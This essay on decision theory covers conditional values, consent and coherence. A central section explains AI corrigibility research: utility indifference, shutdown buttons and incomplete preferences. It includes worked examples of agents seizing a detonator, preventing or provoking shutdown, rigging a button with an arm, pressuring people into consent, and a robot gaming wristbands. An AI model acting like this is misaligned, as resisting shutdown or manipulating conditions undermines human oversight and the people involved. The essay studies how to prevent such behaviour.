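The agent in the first row wants consent, because nothing else can satisfy its desire. The agent in the second row counts a refusal as success, since "if she consents, I learn the facts" is trivially true when she doesn't consent (at least as logicians usually read "if"). It would rather she refused than risk consent without learning. Raising the last column by some amount has the same effect on choices as subtracting that amount from the other two columns, so the three rows correspond to constants of 0, 3 and 1.5. McDaniel and Bradley's account explains why neither 0 nor 3 seems right, but 1.5 depends on how likely the agent is to learn the facts, which isn't part of the desire.

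The ice cream example is more complicated because its condition is that the desire itself survives. Derek Parfit called such desires implicitly conditional on their own persistence. Suppose a woman wants to know what archaeologists will find in a tomb, provided she still cares when they open it. She has a motive to maintain her curiosity by reading about tombs if her constant is too low, and to let her curiosity fade if the constant is too high.

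Parfit thought that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. This may seem to imply that nothing that happens after our deaths could matter to our desires, since the dead don't care about anything. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, replies that this argument relies on an equivocation and that Parfit isn't committed to its conclusion. The two cases do seem different, since a woman who dies before they open the tomb hasn't changed her mind the way someone who loses interest in it has.

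### Compensating the agent

AI researchers worked out the mathematics of these constants because they wanted machines that wouldn't interfere with their own off switches. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a guard who can blow it up if it misbehaves. A clever AI would take control of the detonator first. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion without changing anything else it wants.

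He grouped possible worlds by their history up to some event *X*, such as the result of a quantum measurement that will set off the explosives. Within a group *E*, let *E*₁ be the worlds where the event happens and *E*₀ the worlds where it doesn't. If *u* is the original utility and *U* is its average over a set of worlds, the new utility *v* is the same as *u* in *E*₀, while in *E*₁ it is

$$v = u - U(E_1) + U(E_0)$$

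The first correction removes what the agent expected to get if the event happened, and the second adds what it expected to get if the event didn't happen. The average of *v* over *E*₁ is therefore *U*(*E*₀), so the agent gains nothing by changing the probability of the event. For consent, the formula subtracts 1.5 if the woman speaks fast, but 3 if the agent has found out beforehand that she speaks slowly, because the history is then different.

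Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement because its probability stays fixed. If the agent became certain that the event would happen, the formula would require the average utility of worlds that had become impossible, which means dividing zero by zero.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analysed a similar idea for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts once, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. Its utility function is *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button and *U*ₛ, which rewards shutting down, if somebody does. They proved that if the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will accept a loss to prevent the press, and if it is too high, the agent will accept a loss to cause it. An agent that can't reach the button might do harm so that somebody else will press it.

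They therefore added a correction to *U*ₛ that depends on the agent's first action *a*:

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a]$$

This agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, and it won't give up anything to change the probability of a press. But before it sees whether the button has been pressed, it acts exactly as if it were certain that nobody will press it. Soares and colleagues found two serious problems with this.

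One problem is that the agent won't prepare for the case it is indifferent to. Suppose the agent in the consent example can pay 0.1 for a recorder that catches everything the woman says. The recorder raises the value of consent from 1.5 to 3, so if the probability of consent is 0.2, the recorder is worth 0.3, more than its price. But the adjusting constant also rises from 1.5 to 3, which cancels the gain, so the agent won't buy the recorder at any price. Similarly, an agent indifferent to shutdown wouldn't accept even a slight inconvenience to make sure that the machines it builds also shut down.

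Subtracting a fixed constant has the opposite fault. If we always subtract 1.5, the agent buys the recorder, but consent is then worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 to it. The agent now gains 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 and loses 1 by applying pressure, so it again has a motive to do so.

The other problem is that the agent may use the condition to avoid bad news. Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the average utility without a press is 10. Since the correction compensates the agent for a press with that average, the agent expects 10 either way and builds the arm. Similarly, a compensated agent that cared about the coin might bully the woman into consenting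 whenever it landed tails.

Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, and think it might be fixable by asking what would have happened without a press instead of averaging over the cases where no press occurs. They think the failure to prepare is harder to fix. They say Armstrong's version avoids that failure but can make the agent take bad gambles, as if it had false beliefs.

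Indifference also gives the compensated agent no reason to leave the woman alone if pressuring her would take no effort or resources. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) similarly notes that when an agent is kept exactly indifferent to shutdown, its choice of action is often undefined.

### Choosing a condition the agent can't affect

We could change the condition instead of adjusting the constant. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call an event *unriggable* if the agent's actions cannot change its probability. If the condition is unriggable, the constant can take any value without giving the agent a reason to interfere.

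Their example is a robot at a concert where only adults may drink. The robot hands out wristbands at the door and later serves drinks at the bar. It gains 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each it serves to someone without. It also loses 1 each time it asks for identification. A human checks 1% of the people it hasn't asked, and the robot loses 1 for each mistake the human finds. Half the customers are adults, and each looks the right age with probability 2/3.

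If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look like adults, it can expect about 0.50 per customer. If it gives them to everybody, it can expect 0.99, so it gives them to everybody. The wristbands were supposed to identify whom the robot should serve, but it uses them to get more customers.

To remedy this, Armstrong and O'Rourke make the reward depend on whether the customer *would* have a wristband if the robot had always asked for identification. That depends only on the customer's age, which the robot can't change, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

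For consent, the condition could be that the woman would agree if asked politely. Suppose this is true with probability 0.2. The agent still has reason to buy the recorder and to ask her, since asking is how it learns the facts. But it gains nothing by pressuring her, because pressure adds consent only in cases where she wouldn't have agreed to a polite request, and the agent places no value on the facts in those cases.

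The drawback is that the agent no longer cares whether she *actually* consents. If it is confident that she would agree, it may as well read her diary without asking. Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise the general difficulty and say the method doesn't suit cases where people want to use the condition to exercise real control.

They suggest another method for such cases. A human could check customers at random, and the robot could be rewarded only for those customers, based on their real age. Because the robot doesn't know in advance who will be checked, it has to treat every customer as if they will be. Similarly, an agent that cared about consent only when an independent person had asked for it, and couldn't tell when that was, would gain nothing by pressuring people to consent.

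### Refusing to compare

The third remedy is to give the agent no preference at all between outcomes where the condition holds and outcomes where it doesn't. The agent's preferences would then violate Completeness, so no single utility function could represent them.

Elliott Thornley (2025) develops this proposal for the shutdown problem in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. He suggests training an agent to have preferences between possible lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, so that it has no reason to prolong or shorten its life. He mentions a suggestion by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that the idea could apply wherever we want an agent to have preferences within each of several contexts but not between them, which would include consent.

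Having no preference is different from being indifferent. Thornley's example is someone who chooses at random between pistachio ice cream and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always prefers mint with chips to plain mint. If she were indifferent between pistachio and mint, she would prefer mint with chips to pistachio. An agent that relies on a fixed constant to stay indifferent has a similar problem, because any surprise about how interesting the woman's facts are will make it want her consent or want to avoid it. An adjustable constant has to change with every such surprise, but an agent needs no constant if it has no preference between outcomes where the condition holds and outcomes where it doesn't.

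But preferences between outcomes don't tell the agent how to choose between actions that could lead to either case. In the comments on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley explains a rule he calls Timestep Dominance, under which one option is better than another if its expected utility is at least as high given shutdown at each possible time, and higher given shutdown at some time. In his example, leaving the button alone gives the agent 1 unit of utility at the first step and a 10% chance of surviving to gain another 2. Blocking the button gives it 0 at the first step and a 90% chance of surviving to gain 2. An ordinary agent blocks the button, because the expected utility of blocking is 1.8 and that of leaving it alone is 1.2. Thornley's agent leaves the button alone, because that is better by 1 for any given time of shutdown.

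A similar rule for consent forbids pressure. If the woman consents, the agent gets 3 without pressure and 2 with it. If she refuses, the agent gets 0 without pressure and −1 with it. In both cases, the agent does better by not applying pressure.

A commenter worried that the rule would prevent an agent from making any sacrifice for a later gain, since the agent might be shut down first. Thornley replied that neither option dominates in such cases, so the rule doesn't decide between them and the agent needs further principles. Buying the recorder is an example, because it helps if the woman consents and loses 0.1 if she refuses. Thornley's 2025 paper derives a stronger rule, under which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how its options affect the probability of each length of life. If the agent in the consent example treated the probability of consent as fixed at 0.2, it would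 buy the recorder, which is worth 0.3, and still not apply pressure.

### Objections to incomplete preferences

Critics have argued that preferential gaps don't last. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* claims that agents tend to fill their gaps to avoid the risk of a money pump, a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Thornley answers that an agent can keep its gaps if it makes a plan and sticks to it. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers theorems supporting the view that such agents needn't choose badly.

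An agent that sticks to its plans may still act *as if* it had preferences where it has gaps, which commenters call "trammelling". Thornley argues that this is harmless because it can turn a gap into a preference but can't reverse an existing preference, and the agent already prefers not to resist shutdown. He assumes that resisting always requires the agent to give up something it values, no matter when the shutdown comes. That is plausible when pressuring people takes time and effort, but an agent that enjoyed flattering people could influence their consent without giving anything up.

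The agent may also influence *when* it gets consent without changing the overall probability of consent. Suppose the woman's facts are equally likely to be worth 3 or 1, the probability of consent is 1/2 either way, and she tells the agent everything if she consents. Consent is then worth 2 on average. If the agent can arrange for her to consent exactly when her facts are worth 3, she still consents half the time, but her consent is worth 3. An agent that follows Thornley's stronger rule therefore gains 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 by interfering, and will give up as much as 0.5 in value to do so. This is close to the trick with the coin and the arm. One commenter on the shutdown post explained that it matters that the probability stays the same only on average, because people want the button to work in the particular situations where they choose to press it.

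*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) raises a more abstract difficulty. Negative Dominance is the principle that you should prefer one gamble to another only if you prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Suppose an agent scores outcomes on knowledge and on friendship, prefers one outcome to another only if it is better on both, and compares gambles by their average scores. A 50/50 gamble between (4, −1) and (−1, 4) averages 1.5 on each score, so the agent prefers it to a certain (1, 1), even though it prefers neither possible result to (1, 1). The paper shows that incomplete preferences of this general kind can't satisfy both Negative Dominance and the Independence axiom.

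This doesn't seem to be a problem for the consent agent as long as its preferences within each case are complete. If the agent prefers one gamble because that gamble does better on average given consent, then at least one of the gamble's outcomes with consent must be better than one of the other gamble's outcomes with consent.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that these agents perform badly. He compares them to a man who reasons that he will either go to jail for not paying his taxes or he won't, and that he is better off keeping the money in both cases. The man forgets that paying affects whether he goes to jail. In Thorstad's example, an agent has two moves in which to collect coins but can press a button to get three more moves. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects every coin. Thornley's agent chooses at random between the short game and the long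 one, however many coins the long one offers.

The consent agent makes the same mistake about asking politely. Suppose that the woman would volunteer her facts with probability 0.05, and that a polite request raises this to 0.2 but lowers the agent's utility by 0.1. The agent reasons that asking is a waste of effort whether or not she is going to consent, so it never asks. A compensated agent doesn't ask either, since it won't give up any utility to change the probability of consent.

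### Asking and bullying

Another way to prevent pressure is to make the agent dislike it. Thorstad suggests something similar for shutdown in reply to Thornley, who proves that under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better if nobody presses the shutdown button will reliably prevent the press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad objects that an agent that respects people's wishes would care about tampering, at least once somebody has asked it to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting on a walk but, once told to drop it, would rather do so than keep it. A request is also evidence that the agent should stop, since people who ask a machine to stop probably have a reason.

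Suppose, then, that the agent's constant is zero but that applying pressure lowers its utility by a further 3. Here is what each agent does when consent leads to learning half the time, taking each choice by itself:

| Remedy | Asks politely | Buys the recorder | Applies pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed constant of 1.5 | No | Yes | Only if it has the recorder |
| Constant that adjusts to each action | No | No | No |
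| Condition the agent can't affect | Yes | Yes | No |
| No preference across the condition | No | The dominance rule is silent | No |
| Separate dislike of pressure | Yes | Yes | No |

Soares and colleagues distrust the last remedy, though it looks as good as any. An agent with a penalty for manipulation still wants what manipulation would get it, so it has a reason to look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. If the agent dislikes only threats and nagging, it may try flattery. They compare such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

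Their objection is strong when nobody can list all the ways a very capable agent might influence the condition. It is then safer for the agent to have no interest in whether the condition holds, even if it also stops doing some useful things. This suits a shutdown button, which we want the agent to leave alone.

Consent is different, because we want people to ask for it. Neither a constant nor a gap in the agent's preferences can distinguish a polite request from bullying if both lead to consent. Someone who values her friends' secrets only when they choose to share them is probably glad when they do, and would ask but not nag. She needs a constant low enough to make her want their consent, and a separate dislike of pressuring them that outweighs what she could gain by it.

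## Whether exceptions make coherence empty, and when they are useful

The exceptions so far have been coherent because we described outcomes in enough detail, such as whether the agent's mind was sound or whether somebody had consented. But if we can add any detail we like, we can make even absurd preferences look coherent.

### A circle of preferences about a test result

Suppose a laboratory has a woman's medical test result. On Friday it will destroy the result, post it to her or tell a friend of hers, whichever she chooses. She would rather nobody learned the result than learn it herself, because she dreads bad news. She would rather learn it herself than have only her friend know, because it is private. And she would rather her friend knew than nobody did, because he has offered to look and refusing would hurt his feelings.

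She has told the laboratory to destroy the result. The laboratory charges $1 for each change, and she would pay more than $1 to satisfy each of her preferences. On Monday it offers to tell her friend instead, and she pays. On Tuesday it offers to post the result to her, and she pays again. On Wednesday it offers to destroy the result, and she pays a third time. She now has her original arrangement and $3 less.

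This is a money pump. No utility function over the three arrangements fits her preferences, because it would have to assign "nobody learns" a higher utility than itself.

A common objection to money pumps is that the woman could foresee where the trades lead and refuse to make them. *A Deluxe Money Pump* (Dougherty, 2013) offers a version of the argument designed to avoid this objection. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) adds that she would be safe if she settled for the first acceptable arrangement instead of always trading up. It also cites a review of over 100 studies that found no evidence of anyone exploiting people who violate the axioms in this way. But even if no one exploits her, her preferences still don't determine which of the three arrangements she should choose.

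### Removing the circle

The woman can reply that we have described her options too crudely. Destroying the result when her friend has offered to look hurts him, and destroying it when she could only have looked herself hurts nobody. If we count these as different outcomes, her preferences are no longer circular:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Nobody learns, and the alternative was learning it herself | 3 |
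| She learns | 2 |
| Her friend learns | 1 |
| Nobody learns, and the alternative was her friend learning | 0 |

This is often a fair reply. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest prefers a big apple to an orange and an orange to a small apple, but when choosing between the two apples, he politely takes the small one and leaves the big one for his host. His preferences are coherent once we include politeness in the outcomes.

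Unfortunately, the trick works whatever the agent chooses. Suppose an agent is offered three options in pairs. If we describe each option by what else was on offer, there are six outcomes, and each appears in only one choice. We can then give a utility of 1 to whatever the agent picks and 0 to whatever it rejects. *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, a post on LessWrong, makes the same point about whole histories, observing that any system, even a rock, maximises a utility function that gives a high score to whatever the system does.

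An unlimited supply of exceptions would therefore make every agent coherent, and calling an exception coherent would tell us nothing about it.

### Which differences count

The philosopher John Broome raised this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and again in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). He answered that we may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He called such a difference a *justifier*. Alternatively, we could let people divide outcomes as finely as they like but require them to be indifferent between outcomes when there is no justifier.

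If refusing the friend really would hurt him, the woman has a justifier. Filipović contrasts this sort of case with that of Herb, an investor who prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb wants only to make money, but he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have bought Volkswagen. The other shares on offer don't affect how much a Fiat share will earn, so they don't seem to justify his preference.

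The exception for mind-damaging truths easily passes Broome's test, since nearly everyone has reason to care whether their mind is intact. It is also coherent without the test, because the outweighing, cancelling and reversing agents all rank their four outcomes without a cycle, and describing those outcomes doesn't require mentioning the other available options.

Broome argued, however, that many decision theorists can't accept his test. They follow David Hume in holding that no preference is irrational by itself and that people can be irrational only by having preferences that conflict, but the test counts some preferences as irrational on their own. Filipović thinks the test is also hard to apply. In Broome's example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when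 he could be climbing. Filipović imagines instead that Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly is a justifier, we first have to decide whether it makes Maurice's preference rational, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

The philosopher James Dreier (1996) tried to solve the problem without condemning any single preference. If the woman's new ranking is genuine, she must also prefer nobody learning, with nobody's feelings hurt, to her friend learning. She can't face this choice while her friend's feelings depend on it, but she can imagine that he wouldn't mind. Dreier called such preferences *non-practical*. If she finds she would still rather her friend knew, her preferences are circular, and his feelings weren't what made the difference.

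Filipović objects that Herb could have all the non-practical preferences Dreier requires and his choices would still look just as foolish. Mamou objects that someone can pass one of Dreier's imaginary comparisons for reasons that have nothing to do with her circle, so the test would need a great many comparisons. Both objections are right if we want a test of good sense. Dreier's test is more useful as a test of coherence, because it can catch someone whose explanation doesn't match her other preferences. We use the same kind of test when we ask whether a person would want a truth if she were going to lose her mind anyway.

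Mamou thinks decision theory assumes that the description of a choice already includes everything the agent cares about, and does not address whether that description is a good one. As Filipović points out, Herb can still avoid the charge of incoherence by saying that he cares about which other options are available. But people have to fix their descriptions in advance. If the woman says that only her friend's feelings make the difference, and then pays to have him told on a day when he would rather not know, she can't make her choices coherent by adding another exception afterwards.

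### Whether the new description stops the pump

Filipović argues that a money pump still works on Maurice after we redescribe his options. Maurice will pay to go to Rome instead of climbing, pay again to stay at home, and pay a third time to go climbing once somebody offers him the climb and makes him feel like a coward. Broome thought this was unfair to Maurice, since the offer changes what staying at home means. He compared it to stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović replies that the person making the offers hasn't used any knowledge that Maurice lacks.

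In the woman's case, the answer depends on whether what she minds will last. When her friend offers to look, the utility of destroying the result falls from 3 to 0. She pays $1 to let him look, which is worth 1, and then $1 to look herself, which is worth 2. On Wednesday the laboratory offers to destroy the result. If she minds only about the alternative available at that moment, destroying the result is worth 3 again, and she pays for it. But if she minds about her friend being hurt, destroying it is still worth 0, because he will be just as hurt to hear on Friday that she had it destroyed after he offered to look. In that case she keeps her money and reads the result.

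She has spent $2 and may wish that her friend had never offered. But she got something she wanted for each dollar, and she doesn't repeat the trades. An exception that depends on how things turn out protects her from the money pump, but one that depends on what else was on offer may not.

### What coherence arguments prove

AI safety researchers have argued for years about how much money pumps and related theorems prove. Many, including Yudkowsky, have said that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes get a worse outcome, by its own standards, than it could have had. They inferred from this that advanced AI systems would be expected-utility maximisers.

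Thornley replied in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from the four axioms and doesn't mention losses. Dutch book arguments, which show that people with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that are sure to lose, constrain beliefs but not preferences. The complete class theorem does rule out choosing policies that are needlessly bad, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. (The agent with no preference about whether a woman consents has incomplete preferences, so this theorem doesn't apply to it.)

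Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems* with a short proof that an agent nobody can money-pump has no circular preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but said that avoiding circular preferences is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. By the end of the exchange, they agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether anybody had made a serious mistake. Another commenter thought that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. On Yudkowsky's looser definition, a coherence theorem needs only to show that people who avoid hurting themselves in some way are consistent in a corresponding way.

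None of this is a problem for the cancelling agent, which satisfies all four axioms. An agent that would never risk its mind for any amount of truth violates Continuity, but it may also be safe from exploitation. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson claims to have compelling money pumps for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, but not for Continuity.

To keep coherence from being empty, *Coherence of Caches and Agents* proposes testing whether an agent maximises some utility function over how things stand at the end. If an agent always swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie, the only such function that fits gives all three the same utility. The woman fails this test in the same way if the outcome includes only who knows her result on Friday.

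But this rule is too strict for many exceptions. One reader of the post mentioned a man who wants to be out of debt eventually and also to act honourably throughout. A crossword solver cares how she gets the answer, and someone who respects her friends' privacy cares how she learned what she knows. Broome's test seems better because it lets people care about the past when they have a reason to.

### Preferences that change with the news

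The applicant who leaves her letter sealed when her chance of good news is 1/4 but opens it when the chance is 3/4 may also look easy to exploit. A trickster could charge her to keep the letter sealed and later charge her again to open it.

This works only if something raises her probability from 1/4 to 3/4. Suppose a hint will move it to either 3/4 or 0. The average has to be 1/4, so the chance that it goes up is only one in three. If it drops to 0, she knows she didn't get the job and won't pay to open the letter, so the trickster can't count on both payments. If it goes up, opening the letter is worth 0.15 to her, so she gets something for her second payment, just as she got extra time to hope in return for her first. She also doesn't end up where she started, because she has received news between the two payments.

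It would be different if her preference changed without any news. Suppose she has arranged for someone to open the letter on Wednesday. On Monday she pays $1 to cancel this, and on Tuesday, having learned nothing, she pays $1 to restore it, so she has paid $2 for an arrangement she already had. A fixed belief utility φ can't explain this, since it always gives the same preference at the same probability.

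### What a listener learns from an exception

An exception can be coherent but not worth stating, as the 2010 commenter thought. We can judge whether an exception is worth stating by asking what someone who already knew the person's other values would gain from hearing it.

One gain is in prediction. Suppose there are five truths a woman might learn, one at a time, and we want to predict her choices whether or not she suffers mind damage. If ignorance with a sound mind has utility 0, and damage could change the value of each truth in its own way, we need eleven numbers: five for the truths in a sound mind, five for the truths in a damaged mind, and one for damage alone. If damage always outweighs the truths and never changes their value, we need only six. If damage cancels the value of every truth, we also need only six. The exception is therefore no more complicated than the sceptic's account,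 and it leads to different predictions. (When the damage is terrible and the truth is only mildly interesting, they rarely differ in practice.)

Stating an exception can also help a person explain herself. Suppose a woman doesn't want to read her late sister's diary. If a friend thinks she is afraid of being upset, he may offer to read her only the cheerful pages. If she says she would hate to know anything her sister wanted to keep private, he will understand that she doesn't want to hear those pages either.

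An exception matters most when somebody else has to decide for the person who made it. Suppose a woman tells her brother, "I always want to know the truth about my health, except if I get dementia." Years later she has dementia, and a doctor finds a mild heart condition. Her brother must decide whether to tell her. Assume she could understand the news and it wouldn't distress her. If he knew only that she valued the truth at 3 and a sound mind at 10, he would tell her, since her mind is already damaged, but he doesn't tell her because he knows about the exception.

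That is the right decision if she meant that the truth would no longer have value to her. But if she meant only that she would never trade her mind for a truth, her brother has withheld something she would have wanted, and she would have done better to mention no exception. If he could influence whether the condition holds, she would also need to tell him how much she wants it to hold.

### Exceptions as rules of thumb

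Exceptions can also save effort. A cancelling agent that is certain to suffer damage if it listens can refuse without estimating the truth's value, whereas an outweighing agent has to estimate it first, which may be difficult without learning something about the truth.

However, many exceptions that save effort aren't part of a person's utility function. Suppose a woman never reads anonymous letters. One in fifty would be worth 3 to her and the rest nothing. Sorting them takes effort worth 0.1 per letter. The net value of sorting is 3/50 − 0.1 = −0.04 per letter, so she is right to throw them all away. If one in twenty were worth reading, the net value would be 3/20 − 0.1 = 0.05, and she should drop the rule.

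In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky calls instrumental value a "leaky abstraction", a programmer's term for a simplification that sometimes fails because of details it leaves out. The woman's rule is such a simplification, so if a friend has already sorted her letters for free, she should read the ones he recommends.

We can find out what kind of exception somebody has by asking whether she would still want it without the usual consequences. A woman who avoids gossip because it is usually false and often hurtful should be willing to hear some that is true and will hurt nobody. If she still doesn't want to hear it, her exception is probably in her utility function.

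Confusing terminal values with instrumental ones leads people to add exceptions they don't need. An agent built only to spread its genes wouldn't have to value eating for its own sake, because it could work out that starving agents leave few descendants. Yudkowsky describes people who miss this and think the agent would starve. Likewise, an agent that wants truth doesn't need a separate exception for every danger to its other goals, as long as it has time to work out the consequences.

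Rules of thumb can also be wrong from the start. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* compares the instrumental values that a planner remembers to a *cache*, a store of earlier results that saves a computer from calculating them again. If a cache of Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the two before it, lists 3, 5 and 11 in a row, we can see an error without checking the rest. People's remembered values can go wrong too, for example when they pick up a catchy idea about how important it is to spread that idea.

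A person can check her own rules in the same way. Suppose a patient avoids a leaflet about her illness as if reading it were worth −5. On reflection, she expects the leaflet to help her choose a treatment, worth 4, and to frighten her, worth −1. If nothing else is at stake, reading it is worth 3, so her rule is wrong. She is comparing remembered values with one another and with what she ultimately wants, so this check can't show that an exception in her utility function is mistaken.

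### Lists that never end

Someone who values information for its own sake may start with an exception for information that would damage her mind, then add secrets, spoilers, trivia and the design of nuclear bombs, and end the list with "and so on". Each named exception may be useful, but "and so on" shows only that she expects to find more. If she adds an exception whenever she doesn't want to know something, her claim to value information becomes empty, because no choice she makes could conflict with it.

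A long list of exceptions doesn't necessarily make coherence empty. Suppose someone names ten circumstances and says that any one of them cancels the value of information. The circumstances can combine in 1,024 ways, but we can work out from her list whether she values information in each case. If she has to judge each combination separately, we might need 1,024 answers from her before we can predict what she will want to know.

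We must also be able to recognise the circumstances without first deciding whether the information is worth having. "Except when it would damage my memory" meets this condition, but "except when it would be bad for me to know" doesn't, at least until she says what makes it bad. Wrenn similarly asked people who call truth good "other things being equal" to say which things they mean. A friend who knows she makes exceptions for secrets and spoilers can guess that she won't want to hear about his sister's surprise party, but he couldn't have guessed this from "and so on".
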